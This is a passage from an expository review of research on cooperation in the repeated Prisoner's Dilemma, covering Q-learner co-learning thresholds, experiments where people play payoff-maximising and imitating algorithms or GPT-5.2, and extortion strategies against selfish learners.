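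Schaefer started from the population model behind the basin of attraction, in which players drift towards grim trigger or always defect, whichever earns more. The drift can be pictured as a ball rolling off a hill into one of two valleys. Schaefer calculated the energy that the ball would gain on each side and divided the cooperative side's energy by the other's. This ratio is exactly 1 at δ*, where the two sides mirror each other. Cooperation between learners began to spread when the ratio approached

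δ/(1 − δ) × ε × K(α),

where ε is the exploration rate and K(α) is a correction estimated from the simulations.

For people, Schaefer dropped the last two factors, which gives a threshold of about 0.61 with the running payoffs, slightly above δ*. The learners' cooperation rates correlated at more than 0.8 with those of people in similar games. This is compatible with the large gaps that Kasberger and colleagues found, since two rates can rise together while one remains far below the other. Schaefer presented the boundary as an exploratory finding, without a theory of why it should hold.

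In *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, Janusz Meylahn and Maximilian Schäfer derive a boundary from the learning process. Their learners never stop exploring and never lower their learning rate, as might be necessary in a changing market, so a pair doesn't settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer prove that, at a low enough learning rate, the pair keeps returning to every combination of strategies in which each is a best response to some strategy. They therefore ask what share of the time the pair cooperates.

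They answer this by comparing how easily chance can push a pair of learners out of win-stay lose-shift and out of always defect. A learner changes its strategy when the order of its two Q-values reverses in some state. This is most likely in the state where the two Q-values are closest, so the smallest gap indicates how stable the strategy is.

With the running payoffs and hardly any exploration, a player in a pair of always-defectors loses 40 points by cooperating once, so defection is 40 points ahead in every state. In a pair playing win-stay lose-shift under the same conditions, a player who defects after mutual cooperation gains 30 points now and loses 50 in the next round, so cooperation is ahead by 50δ − 30, or 12.5 points at δ = 0.85. Misleading experience therefore has to shift the learner's estimates by only 12.5 points to break cooperation, compared with 40 to break defection.

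Meylahn and Schäfer set the smallest gaps equal, allowing for exploration at rate ε, and solved for δ. Cooperation should dominate when δ is above

δᶜ = 2(T + P − R − S) / {(1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]}.

The formula does not include the learning rate α. It is a rule of thumb, because the derivation treats the random fluctuations as equally large in both equilibria, although their size depends on the payoffs.

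Simulations to test this covered 13,680 combinations of payoffs, δ, learning rate and exploration rate. Each combination ran for 200 million rounds from ten sets of starting values. The exploration rates were 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and δ ranged from 0.55 to 0.85.

They scored the formula's predictions with the macro F1 score. For cooperation, this combines the share of predicted cooperative cases that were cooperative with the share of cooperative cases that were predicted correctly. It does the same for defection and averages the two results. A perfect rule scores 1, and a rule that always predicts the same outcome scores at most 0.5. The formula scored between 0.85 and 0.95 in the main tests.

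That success depends on how one defines cooperation. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would occur in at least half of all rounds, but only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting whether mutual cooperation would. Near the boundary, pairs spent much of their time in rounds where only one player cooperated. Meylahn and Schäfer also count win-shift lose-shift as a cooperative strategy, although a pair using it defects every other round. They conclude that the boundary best identifies where defection stops dominating.

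### The boundary compared with δ*

Meylahn and Schäfer do not compare their boundary with δ*, but the two are closely related. When exploration becomes very rare, ε approaches zero and the boundary becomes

δᶜ = (T − R + P − S)/(R − P) = δ* × (T − S)/(R − P).

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, T is greater than R and P is greater than S, so T − S is always greater than R − P. The boundary therefore lies above δ*. With the payoffs from the running example, the boundary is 70/50 = 1.4. Since δ can't exceed 1, the formula implies that defection dominates between two such learners however likely another round is.

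Writing both conditions in points shows where the difference comes from:

- Cooperation is risk dominant when δ/(1 − δ) × (R − P) is greater than (T − R) + (P − S).
- Win-stay lose-shift is more stable than always defect when δ × (R − P) is greater than (T − R) + (P − S).

The right-hand sides are identical. On the left, δ/(1 − δ) counts all expected future rounds, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. Win-stay lose-shift punishes a defection with a single round of mutual defection, so only the next round counts. With the running payoffs, a defector loses at most 50 points from this punishment, which is less than the 70 gained by defecting.

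The same algebra gives δᶜ = δ*/(1 − δ*), which is below 1 only if δ* is below one half. With rare exploration, the formula therefore allows cooperation to dominate only in games where δ* is quite low:

| Payoffs | Mutual cooperation possible in equilibrium | δ* | Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium | Cooperation dominates between learners, rare exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120, 90, 40, 0 | from 0.375 | 0.58 | from 0.60 | never |
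| 50, 32, 25, 12 | from 0.72 | 0.82 | never | never |
| 50, 40, 25, 12 | from 0.40 | 0.61 | from 0.67 | never |
| 50, 48, 25, 12 | from 0.08 | 0.39 | from 0.09 | above 0.65 |

More exploration raises the boundary further. In the last game, the boundary is 0.74 at an exploration rate of 5%, 0.84 at 10%, and above 1 at 20%.

The column for rare exploration is an extrapolation. When Meylahn and Schäfer lowered both the learning rate and the exploration rate to 0.025, the macro F1 score fell to 0.82. The boundary also clearly fails in one of Kasberger and colleagues' results with at least 5% exploration. With R = 40 and δ = 0.95, the boundary is far above 1, yet the learners cooperated in 74% of rounds.

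That game lies outside the range that Meylahn and Schäfer tested. They excluded δ above 0.85 because Q-values fluctuate more as δ approaches 1 and the starting values may still have an effect after 200 million rounds. Kasberger and colleagues began with heavy exploration and then reduced it, so their pairs may have reached cooperation early and stayed there. The algebraic comparison between δᶜ and δ* therefore holds, but the boundary does not reliably predict the behaviour of patient learners that rarely explore.

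### Cooperation where equilibrium theory forbids it

Learners can also cooperate when cooperation is not an equilibrium. Suppose each learner has no memory and stores only two Q-values, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't respond to its partner's last move, so it can't punish a defection. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, whatever δ is.

Dolgopolov showed that two such learners using ε-greedy exploration always spend nearly all their time in mutual defection as exploration becomes very rare. A single experiment by one player can start the collapse of cooperation, but the players leave defection only if both experiment at the same moment, which happens much less often.

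With the logit rule, cooperation can prevail. A logit learner is less likely to try an action the further its Q-value is below the other action's, so the gap between Q-values matters as well as the number of experiments. To leave cooperation, one player must try defection, whose Q-value is lower by R − P. To leave defection, both players must try cooperation, perhaps several times in a row, until cooperation's Q-value rises from S to at least P. For two identical learners, cooperation prevails if both players' gaps over all these trials of cooperation add up to less than R − P.

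With the running payoffs, the first joint attempt already involves two gaps of 40 points. Their sum of 80 exceeds 50, so the learners end up defecting at any learning rate. If P were 20 instead of 40, the result would depend on α:

- At α = 0.1, three joint attempts are enough, and the gaps add up to about 68 points. This is less than R − P = 70, so the learners cooperate.
- At α = 0.05, they need five attempts, and the gaps add up to about 114 points. The learners defect.

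Halving the learning rate turns cooperation into defection without any change to the game. Dolgopolov's result depends on where P lies between S and R, but not on the temptation payoff T, which affects both the equilibrium threshold and δ* in the standard theory.

Two learners without memory can also reach cooperation without the logit rule. Their estimates can become coupled, so that they periodically return to cooperation together, as Banchio and Mantegazza described in *Artificial intelligence and spontaneous collusion* (2022), which Kasberger and colleagues summarise.

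This happens because a learner updates only the Q-value of the action it has just taken. Suppose both learners are cooperating and one discovers by chance that defecting earns more. If both then switch to defection, defection's Q-value soon falls because they now earn only the mutual-defection payoff. Cooperation's Q-value has not been updated in the meantime, so it still reflects the earlier rounds of mutual cooperation. Once defection's Q-value drops below cooperation's, both switch back.

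Geng and colleagues calculated when this can last in the one-round donation game, where cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. For two ε-greedy learners with the same starting values, a cooperative resting point exists if

ε < 1 − √(c/b).

With b = 2 and c = 1, the resting point disappears when ε exceeds a limit of about 0.29. Below that limit, cooperation is the preferred action 99.5% of the time at ε = 0.01 and about 74% of the time at ε = 0.25. Learners reach the resting point only if their initial Q-values are optimistic enough.

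This only appears to conflict with Dolgopolov's proof that ε-greedy learners without memory end up defecting. Geng and colleagues follow the average movement of two learners that start out identical, while Dolgopolov allows for random differences between them and considers the very long run. A pair could stay near the cooperative resting point for a long time before the two learners diverge by chance.

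Changing the learning rule can remove the effect. Kasberger and colleagues cite simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes in which pricing algorithms updated their estimates for all actions after each round, including those not taken, and prices quickly fell to the competitive level. Updating this way keeps the estimate for cooperation from becoming outdated.

### Strategy or artefact

This has contributed to a dispute among economists about pricing algorithms. Simulated Q-learners often learn to charge more than the competitive price, and Meylahn and Schäfer describe two positions on this. Calvano and colleagues (2020) and Klein (2021) emphasise that the algorithms punish price cuts and then return to high prices, as a cartel would. Abada and Lambin (2023) reply that such patterns may be artefacts of learning, which they attribute to exploration fading out before the algorithms have learned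 how profitable a price cut would be.

One way to tell these apart is to ask whether a learner with accurate estimates would still cooperate. Learners without memory would not, because defecting always earns more and a partner without memory can't retaliate. Learners playing win-shift lose-shift would not cooperate either. Those playing win-stay lose-shift would cooperate where that strategy is an equilibrium, because its one round of punishment makes defection unprofitable.

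Continued exploration allows an experimental version of the same test, because it corrects outdated estimates. In Kasberger and colleagues' game with R = 32 and δ = 0.95, cooperation fell from 38% to almost nothing when exploration never stopped, so most of it was probably an artefact. With R = 48 and the same δ, continued exploration raised cooperation from 60% to 92%. Abada and Lambin's explanation can't account for that increase, or for the cooperation in Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, where exploration stays constant.

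Even so, some of the remaining cooperation is not strategic. When exploration never fell below 5%, more of Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated unconditionally, which any partner could exploit. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and which one fits depends on the game and the learning rule.

### What co-learning does to the claim about δ*

The 2024 finding that the optimiser opens with defection below δ* and cooperation above it holds for a learner facing fixed, human-like opponents that already tended to cooperate before training began. It does not extend to self-interested reinforcement learners in general. Two learners that start from nothing have to develop that tendency during training, and they may not do so even above δ*.

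Theory does not guarantee even the weaker claim that learners never cooperate below δ*. Kasberger and colleagues' results are consistent with this claim, but they include only three games below δ*. In the repeated donation game, Geng and colleagues prove that win-stay lose-shift is stable when δ exceeds c/(b − c), meaning that learners return to it after small disturbances to their Q-values. With b = 5 and c = 1, it is stable above δ = 0.25, which is lower than the δ* of 0.33. Their simulations of this game do show learners moving from always defect to win-stay lose-shift, but at δ = 0.999, which is above every threshold discussed here.

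Learners also do not necessarily find a strategy that is stable. With R = 48 and δ = 0.5, win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium, yet Kasberger and colleagues' learners cooperated only 3% of the time. Always defect is stable too, and learners need some randomness to leave it. Geng and colleagues' learners update after a batch of several rounds, and smaller batches helped them escape from defection sooner because the estimates were noisier.

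Their analysis of this noise suggests that δ* could still apply to co-learning in one setting. They study the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. With rare exploration and large batches, a Q-learner playing against itself spends more time cooperating if cooperation is risk dominant. Above the equilibrium threshold, the choice between grim trigger and always defect for a whole supergame is a Stag Hunt where cooperation is risk dominant exactly when δ is above δ*.

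A learner that chose between those two complete strategies should therefore favour cooperation above δ*. The learners in these studies instead chose a move in each round, so they could also arrive at win-stay lose-shift, win-shift lose-shift and other rules that the derivation of δ* leaves out.

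## How people play against a payoff-maximising learner

Blonski and colleagues also had their trained optimiser play live participants. This time only the participants could learn over the ten supergames, because the optimiser's policy was frozen. They knew they were playing a machine, whereas the optimiser had learned from records of people playing one another.

### The experiment

The researchers recruited 1,847 participants on the paid-study platform Prolific between September 2023 and January 2024. Each participant faced one type of opponent at one value of δ (0.4, 0.55 or 0.85). The groups with human opponents had about 300 members each, and the others had about 150. The payoffs were again 120, 90, 40 and 0. Participants chose between "Action A" and "Action B", so the words "cooperate" and "defect" did not influence them. They earned £4.70 on average, including a base payment of £2.50.

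Before the first game, participants learned whether their opponent was another person, an algorithm that mimics human behaviour (the imitator) or an algorithm that maximises its own profit (the optimiser). Nobody received the money the algorithms earned, and the instructions did not mention what happened to it.

The table shows how often people opened a supergame with cooperation. It leaves out the first three supergames, which the researchers treated as practice.

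| Opponent | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41% | 53% | 77% |
| Imitator | 26% | 30% | 65% |
| Optimiser | 10% | 8% | 57% |

People might cooperate less with the optimiser because they dislike cooperating with machines or because of how this machine plays. Comparing it with the imitator helps separate the two explanations. The imitator opens with cooperation about as often as people do, so the drop from the first row to the second mainly reflects knowing that the opponent is a machine. That drop is 15 percentage points at δ = 0.4, 23 at 0.55 and 11 at 0.85. Cooperation falls by a further 16, 22 and 8 points respectively from the imitator to the optimiser, so each step is roughly half of the total drop.

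The second step reflects a change in how the opponent was described as well as in how it behaved. Someone told that the opponent maximises its own profit may expect it to defect before seeing its first move.

The second step, the drop from the imitator to the optimiser, is also less certain at δ = 0.85, since Blonski and colleagues report it as significant only for the two lower values of δ. Over all rounds the order reverses, and people cooperated in 54% of rounds against the optimiser and 50% against the imitator. They were more reluctant to open with cooperation against the optimiser, but they cooperated more afterwards, presumably because the optimiser kept cooperating.

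### Learning over ten supergames

In the first supergame, more than half of the participants cooperated in the first round, whichever type of opponent they faced. Below δ*, the optimiser defected every time in that round. People's cooperation fell sharply between the first and second supergames and was close to zero by the tenth.

Across all three values of δ, cooperative openings fell by 1.8 percentage points per supergame against people, 2.4 against the imitator and 3.4 against the optimiser. In a linear fit, cooperation with the imitator started about 12 points below cooperation with people and was about 18 points below by the tenth supergame. The gap at the start suggests that the label matters before people have any experience of how the machine plays. For the optimiser, the gap grew from 20 to 36 points, although a straight line can't show the sudden fall after the first supergame.

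Below δ*, this drift is easy to explain: defection is the best response to a partner that always defects, and people can notice this within a few supergames. Blonski and colleagues find it unsurprising that people learn to mirror an opponent that always opens the same way.

At δ = 0.85, the optimiser opened with cooperation in all three practice supergames, yet people then opened with defection 43% of the time. This is puzzling because mirroring the optimiser would have meant cooperating first, and people are very unlikely to have expected it to defect.

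### What each side earned

The average payoffs per round were:

| | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People playing people | 57.2 | 61.4 | 69.6 |
| People playing the imitator | 59.9 | 64.5 | 66.3 |
| People playing the optimiser | 37.1 | 37.4 | 87.4 |
| Imitator | 46.2 | 47.1 | 63.4 |
| Optimiser | 47.2 | 45.2 | 56.1 |

At δ = 0.85, people earned 87.4 points a round against the optimiser, more than in any other condition and almost as much as they would have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The optimiser earned 56.1, while the imitator, which only copies what ordinary people did, earned 63.4 in the same position. The imitator also earned slightly more than the optimiser at δ = 0.55. The optimiser earned more than the imitator only at δ = 0.4, where the difference was one point.

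This is consistent with the claim that the optimiser's policy was optimal, because that claim was about play against imitations of people who had been playing other people. The live participants differed from those people in two ways.

Live participants cooperated less because they knew they were facing a machine. At δ = 0.55, they opened with cooperation 8% of the time, and defecting in the first round earned the optimiser about 46 points. It would have earned about 83 against people who opened with cooperation 53% of the time.

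Unlike the imitator, they could also learn from one supergame to the next and discover which defections the optimiser would tolerate.

Participants knew which algorithm they faced, so the comparison between the two isn't perfectly fair. The optimiser might have earned more if it had been labelled as the imitator. But a company that uses a payoff-maximising program in a real market could also earn less if its customers or competitors find out.

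Against the imitator, which can't adapt, people earned 14 points a round more than the machine did at δ = 0.4 and 17 more at δ = 0.55. They also earned about three points more than people did against each other, so distrusting the machine was profitable at these values of δ. At δ = 0.85, where a defection puts more future cooperation at risk, people earned about three points less against the imitator than against other people.

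### How rarely the optimiser retaliated

Blonski and colleagues do not report how the optimiser responded when live participants defected, but the payoffs and cooperation rates they published allow an inference. Together, these determine how often each outcome occurred, provided they are averages over rounds. The results at δ = 0.55 support that assumption. People cooperated in 6.5% of those rounds, so against a partner that always defects they should earn 0.935 × 40 = 37.4 points a round and their partner 45.2. Both numbers match the published payoffs.

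The same method gave the optimiser's outcome shares at δ = 0.85 earlier. Applying it to the imitator as well gives these estimates:

| At δ = 0.85 | Against the imitator | Against the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 43% | 51% |
| Only the person cooperated | 7% | 3% |
| Only the machine cooperated | 10% | 29% |
| Both defected | 40% | 17% |
| Machine's cooperation rate when the person defected | 20% | 63% |
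| Person's average payoff when cooperating | 77 | 85 |
| Person's average payoff when defecting | 56 | 90 |

When people defected, the optimiser cooperated in the same round about 63% of the time, three times as often as the imitator. The exact percentage depends on small differences between averages, but the payoff gap alone implies that it was at least 56%.

Against the imitator, people earned less in rounds where they defected than in rounds where they cooperated. Against the optimiser, they earned slightly more in rounds where they defected. These averages come from different situations, so they don't measure what a particular person would have gained by switching, but they suggest that people had little financial reason to stop defecting against the optimiser.

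The optimiser lost 40 points each time it cooperated with a defector instead of defecting too. These losses averaged almost 12 points a round, more than the seven by which it trailed the imitator. Some of these choices may have encouraged later cooperation, so punishing every defection would not necessarily have recovered all the lost points.

This leniency probably worked in training, because people playing other people often go back to cooperating after a one-sided defection. A live participant who notices that defection goes unpunished has less reason to cooperate again.

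Blonski and colleagues could check this by training a second optimiser on the choices people made against the first. At δ = 0.85, it would probably still open with cooperation, since 57% is well above the share of cooperative partners needed if those partners play grim trigger, but it should learn to punish more. People could then adapt to the new policy, so the optimiser would have to keep retraining, and the problem would become one of co-learning.

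### When to let the algorithm play

Blonski and colleagues also use the payoffs to work out when a player should delegate decisions to the optimiser. They conclude that someone facing people should never delegate, and that someone facing an optimiser should delegate when δ is below δ* and play in person when δ is above it. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it was not preregistered.

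Payoffs below δ* confirm the advice to defect against an optimiser. Two optimisers that always defect earn 40 points each, while people who played in person earned about 37 because they sometimes cooperated. The advantage is small, and anyone can get it without an algorithm by always defecting.

The advice for δ above δ* is doubtful. People earned far more against the optimiser than it earned against them (87.4 points compared with 56.1), but a player who delegates against an optimiser creates a match between two optimisers, which the payoff table doesn't include. At δ = 0.85, both would open with cooperation. If they kept cooperating, as the learned policy probably implies, each would earn 90 points, so delegating would be slightly better than playing in person.

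If players in a population can choose between playing in person and delegating to an algorithm, Blonski and colleagues expect the population to end up either all human or all algorithmic, depending on the parameters. At δ = 0.55, their payoffs imply that playing in person is better as long as more than about 14% of the others do so too. If two optimisers earn 90 points each at δ = 0.85, that share is 16%. All-human and all-algorithmic populations would then both be stable at either value of δ, since a few players who switched would earn less.

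The advice never to delegate against people also depends on whether they are told they are playing an algorithm. An optimiser that passed as a person would face behaviour much closer to its training data, and in simulations against the imitator it earned more at every δ than the imitator earned against a copy of itself. Secret delegation might therefore be profitable where open delegation isn't, at least until people became suspicious.

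People can cooperate less merely because they suspect that others are using AI. Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, studied people who were not allowed to use AI themselves but knew that other members of their group might consult it. In a public goods game, where each player decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, they cooperated less and thought that lower contributions were appropriate and expected. If the same happened in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the option to delegate would lower the payoffs of people who never delegated.

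In a study described by the Brussels university VUB, people contributed more to a collective goal when they let a configurable agent act for them. Their groups did not succeed more often, though, because the agents responded poorly to unexpected moves by others. Those agents followed their users' settings, so the result does not apply directly to a payoff-maximiser. Still, a fixed policy caused difficulties in both studies.

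### Do such learners make people more predictable?

Blonski and colleagues argue that algorithms make human cooperation more predictable. They test this with two numbers. If people followed δ* exactly, their rate of cooperative openings would not change between δ = 0.4 and 0.55, and it would rise by 100 percentage points between these values and 0.85. The observed differences were:

| Opponent | From δ = 0.4 to 0.55 | From the two lower values to 0.85 |
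|---|---|---|
| Prediction from δ* | 0 points | 100 points |
| Another person | 12 points | 29 points |
| Imitator | 4 points | 37 points |
| Optimiser | −2 points | 48 points |

By both measures, people came closest to the theory when they played against the optimiser. Compared with play against humans, the improvement was statistically significant for the optimiser but not for the imitator.

All of the improvement comes from the two lower values of δ, where people learned to defect. At δ = 0.85 the theory implies that everyone should open with cooperation, but the rate was only 57% against the optimiser, compared with 77% against other people. The rise against the optimiser (48 points) is larger than the rise against other people (30 points) only because it starts from 9% instead of 47%.

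"Predictable" here means close to δ*, not easy to guess. Someone who knew only the group's average and had to guess a participant's opening move against the optimiser would be right about 90% of the time at δ = 0.4 and 92% at δ = 0.55, compared with 59% and 53% for participants facing another person. At δ = 0.85, the guess would be right less often against the optimiser (57%) than against another person (77%).

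The researchers also repeated the analysis after removing games whose moves didn't fit any equilibrium. Rates of opening cooperation against the optimiser were then closer to the theory, at 0%, 4% and 66% for the three values of δ. This is weak confirmation because the filter discards behaviour the theory can't explain.

The experiment therefore supports only the narrower claim that people learn to defect against a partner that always defects. The optimiser always defected at the two values of δ where, according to the theory, players should defect. To find out whether people become more predictable in general, researchers would need to test them against opponents whose behaviour does not already follow the δ* threshold.

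### Other evidence that people exploit machines

In an earlier experiment that closely resembles the imitator condition, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021, *The “Human Factor” in Prisoner’s Dilemma Cooperation*) trained an AI on data from human sessions to mimic human decisions. In Prisoner's Dilemmas with a fixed number of rounds, people cooperated 60% to 80% of the time with other people and only 20% to 40% of the time with the AI. At the start of each task they expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from other people, so fear of being exploited does not explain the gap. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues attribute it to a lack of empathy with the machine.

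In *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), the same team later changed who benefits from the machine's earnings by having the artificial agent act on behalf of a human. They recorded both decisions and beliefs, so they could identify exploitation directly, as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. People were more likely to exploit an artificial agent than a human, even though the agent was acting for a person.

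In the founding study, nobody received the money the machine earned, so participants might have reasoned that cooperating with it would benefit no one. The 2025 result suggests that this reasoning does not fully explain their behaviour. However, the 2025 team found a gap between cooperation with human and artificial partners only in repeated games. In one-shot games, people cooperated about equally with both.

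The closest comparison with a random ending is Anwar and Georgalos's 2026 laboratory experiment, in which 234 students played seven supergames at δ = 0.8 against either GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, or another student. The payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 put δ* at 0.65, so cooperation was risk dominant. Participants knew what kind of partner they had. GPT-5.2 was not trained to maximise its payoff in this game, but like the optimiser at δ = 0.85, it cooperated in the first round of almost every supergame.

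The study varied whether the players could exchange messages:

| Partner and communication | Share of rounds in which participants cooperated |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before each supergame | 84% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% |
| Another student, chat before every round | 76% |

Without chat, people cooperated in the first round 58% of the time, close to the 57% that Blonski and colleagues observed against the optimiser at δ = 0.85. Cooperation broke down in 64% of these supergames, and the human defected first in 99.6% of the breakdowns.

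Exploiting the optimiser cost people little or nothing, but GPT-5.2, without chat, punished almost every defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds. Tit-for-tat best described its play. Always defecting against tit-for-tat earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105 points over a supergame in this experiment, compared with 150 for steady cooperation. At eight pence a point, always-defectors gave up about £3.60 in the one supergame that counted for payment, yet they made up an estimated 40% of the participants GPT-5.2 faced.

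Without chat, the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose with experience, from 34% in the first three supergames to 52% in the last three.

It is less clear that people would have cooperated more with a human. Anwar and Georgalos had no group of students who played each other without chat, so they can't measure a machine penalty, meaning lower cooperation with machines than with people. A rough comparison is Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 40 and δ = 0.75, in which cooperation was equally risky by the basin-of-attraction measure. Their students opened with cooperation 61% of the time when playing each other, hardly more than the 58% against GPT-5.2. The subjects and the number of supergames differ, so this only suggests that the penalty may have been small.

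When participants could chat, they cooperated about eight points more with GPT-5.2 than with another student, but this difference was at the edge of statistical significance and shrank to three points in the last three supergames. A single exchange before the supergame was enough to raise cooperation to this level. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that further conversation had little left to improve because GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation and followed the rules it announced. They also estimate that 40% of participants who chatted with GPT-5.2 every round cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who chatted with a student. This difference is uncertain because unconditional cooperation looks the same as tit-for-tat until somebody defects.

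Two differences between the groups complicate these comparisons. People who chatted with GPT-5.2 played in Lancaster, while the other two groups played in Birmingham. They also had 120 seconds to chat before every round, to allow for the model's response times, while people chatting with another student had 40. These differences are unlikely to explain a 35-point effect of chat, but they could matter for an eight-point difference between partners.

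Groups may behave differently from pairs. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one programmed player in a public goods game and labelled the programmed player as either human or AI. The label made no significant difference to contributions, and the data rule out an effect larger than about four tokens out of 100. But participants had no way to treat the AI differently from the humans, because they saw only the group's total contribution and anyone who held back to exploit the AI would also have hurt two other people.

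*We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm* (Dolan, 2026) reports experiments with more than 6,000 participants, who gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. People can be willing to punish a machine and also willing to exploit one. This combination is difficult for a payoff-maximiser, because people may punish its defections as they would a person's, yet be less reluctant to exploit its cooperation.

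In the founding study and both Jaume I experiments, people cooperated less with machines than with other people in repeated games without conversation, even when the machines imitated human play. Anwar and Georgalos also found that people often defect on a machine unprovoked. The difference in cooperation disappears in the 2025 one-shot games and when people can talk to the machine. As Anwar and Georgalos note, Crandall and colleagues found in *Cooperating with machines* (2018) that a machine's pre-programmed messages roughly doubled mutual cooperation with people. Messages might also raise cooperation with the optimiser at δ = 0.85, but a player that tolerated most defections could make few credible threats.

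## Partners who shape what a selfish learner finds profitable

A payoff-maximising learner cooperates when its partner's responses make cooperation profitable. In the founding study, those responses came from recordings of people who were not trying to teach the learner anything. A partner that chooses its responses to influence the learner can get it to cooperate at values of δ where the optimiser defected, and can even keep most of the gains for itself.

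### The best response to committed tit-for-tat

Suppose the partner commits to tit-for-tat, so it will copy the learner's last move whatever happens. With the running payoffs of 120, 90, 40 and 0, these are the totals for the learner's main options:

| Learner's plan | Formula | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.55 | δ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | R/(1 − δ) | 128.6 | 150.0 | 200.0 | 600.0 |
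| Always defect | T + δP/(1 − δ) | 137.1 | 146.7 | 168.9 | 346.7 |
| Defect every other round | (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) | 131.9 | 142.9 | 172.0 | 432.4 |
| Defect once, then cooperate | T + δS + δ²R/(1 − δ) | 131.6 | 144.0 | 180.5 | 553.5 |

Always cooperating is better than always defecting once δ reaches the equilibrium threshold of 0.375, and better than the last two plans once δ reaches (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3. In both of those plans, the learner gains 30 points by defecting but must then accept 0 instead of 90 in the next round to restore cooperation. The learner should therefore always cooperate whenever δ is at least 0.375.

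Alternating is the harder temptation to remove whenever T + S is greater than R + P, as it is with the payoffs Garrido-Merchán uses. With the running payoffs, T + S is smaller (120 compared with 130).

The optimiser always opened with defection at δ = 0.4 and 0.55, but against committed tit-for-tat it should have cooperated at both values, even though they are below δ*, because a learner whose only partner plays tit-for-tat doesn't risk meeting a defector.

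### Extortion

Two players who keep cooperating under tit-for-tat earn the same. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a partner can also impose an unequal split. The partner picks an extortion factor χ and plays a strategy with a one-round memory that guarantees

partner's average − P = χ × (learner's average − P)

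in the long run, whatever the learner does. With χ = 3, the partner always gains three times as much over the mutual-defection payoff as the learner gains.

With the running payoffs, one strategy that does this for χ = 3 is:

| Last round | Partner's chance of cooperating next |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 75% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 30% |
| Only the learner cooperated | 50% |
| Both defected | 0% |

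Press and Dyson proved the general result with determinants, but simple counting is enough for this example. Over a long game, the partner must switch from cooperation to defection as often as it switches back. If f is the share of rounds with each outcome, with the partner's move written first, then

0.25 × f(CC) + 0.7 × f(CD) = 0.5 × f(DC).

Adding up the payoffs for each outcome gives

3 × (learner's average − 40) − (partner's average − 40) = 100 × f(CC) + 280 × f(CD) − 200 × f(DC).

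The right-hand side is 400 times the difference between the two sides of the first equation, so it is zero. The learner's strategy affects how often each outcome occurs, but it can't change this relation.

The learner can still choose how much both players earn:

| Learner's strategy | Learner's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40 | 40 |
| Cooperate half the time at random | 49.3 | 67.9 |
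| Always cooperate | 60 | 100 |

The learner does best by always cooperating. The partner cooperates in only two thirds of the rounds, so the learner earns 60 points instead of the 90 it would earn from mutual cooperation. It can't earn more, because the partner would have to gain three times as much as the learner did, and the game's payoffs don't allow that. In Press and Dyson's example, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and the same factor of 3, the extortioner earns about 3.73 a round and its victim 1.91.

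At χ = 10 the partner would earn 104.5 points and the learner 46.5, so the partner gains little from the higher factor and the learner has much less reason to cooperate. As χ grows, the partner's average approaches 106.7 and the learner's falls towards 40.

These are long-run averages, and a learner that discounts the future is harder to extort. Against the strategy above, cooperating in every situation is the best response once δ reaches 8/11, or about 0.73, so a learner with δ = 0.85 should still cooperate. Cooperating is hardest to justify after mutual defection, when the partner is certain to defect again and the learner must give up 40 points to restart cooperation.

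A learner doesn't have to understand any of this to end up cooperating. Press and Dyson simulated players facing an extortioner with an extortion factor of 5. The players made small changes to their strategies in whatever direction raised their own score. All of them reached full cooperation, although Press and Dyson did not prove that this must always happen. They also showed that a longer memory doesn't help the extortioner's opponent.

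A player has reason to resist the extortioner only if it expects the extortioner to change its strategy. It can then refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs, in the hope of a better offer. Press and Dyson compare this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing.

People do refuse to cooperate with extortioners, even when cooperating would earn them more. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds against a computer program without knowing that it was one. Some faced an extortioner with a factor of 3. Others faced a generous program, which accepted the larger share of any loss relative to mutual cooperation. In both cases, students earned an extra third of a cent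 for each extra cent the program earned, so the financial incentive to cooperate was the same. Cooperation started at 31% in both groups. By the last three rounds, it was 85% with the generous program and 33% with the extortioner.

Knowing that the opponent is a machine seems to weaken this resistance. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that people who knew this and played long enough came to cooperate about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs ended up earning more than they would have from mutual cooperation.

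A selfish learner's high cooperation rate is not evidence of a fair arrangement, because an extortionate partner can also produce it. In the example, the learner cooperates in every round while its partner defects in a third of them.

### When learning rules compete

If selfish learners are this easy to steer, selfishness may be a poor learning rule even for someone who cares only about their own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues tested this by letting learning rules compete.

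The main example is the donation game, in which a player who cooperates gives up 1 point so that the partner gains 2. Each player starts with a randomly chosen strategy that responds to the previous round. At each learning step, a player considers a slightly altered version of its strategy. A selfish learner adopts the new version if doing so raises its own long-run payoff against the partner's current strategy.

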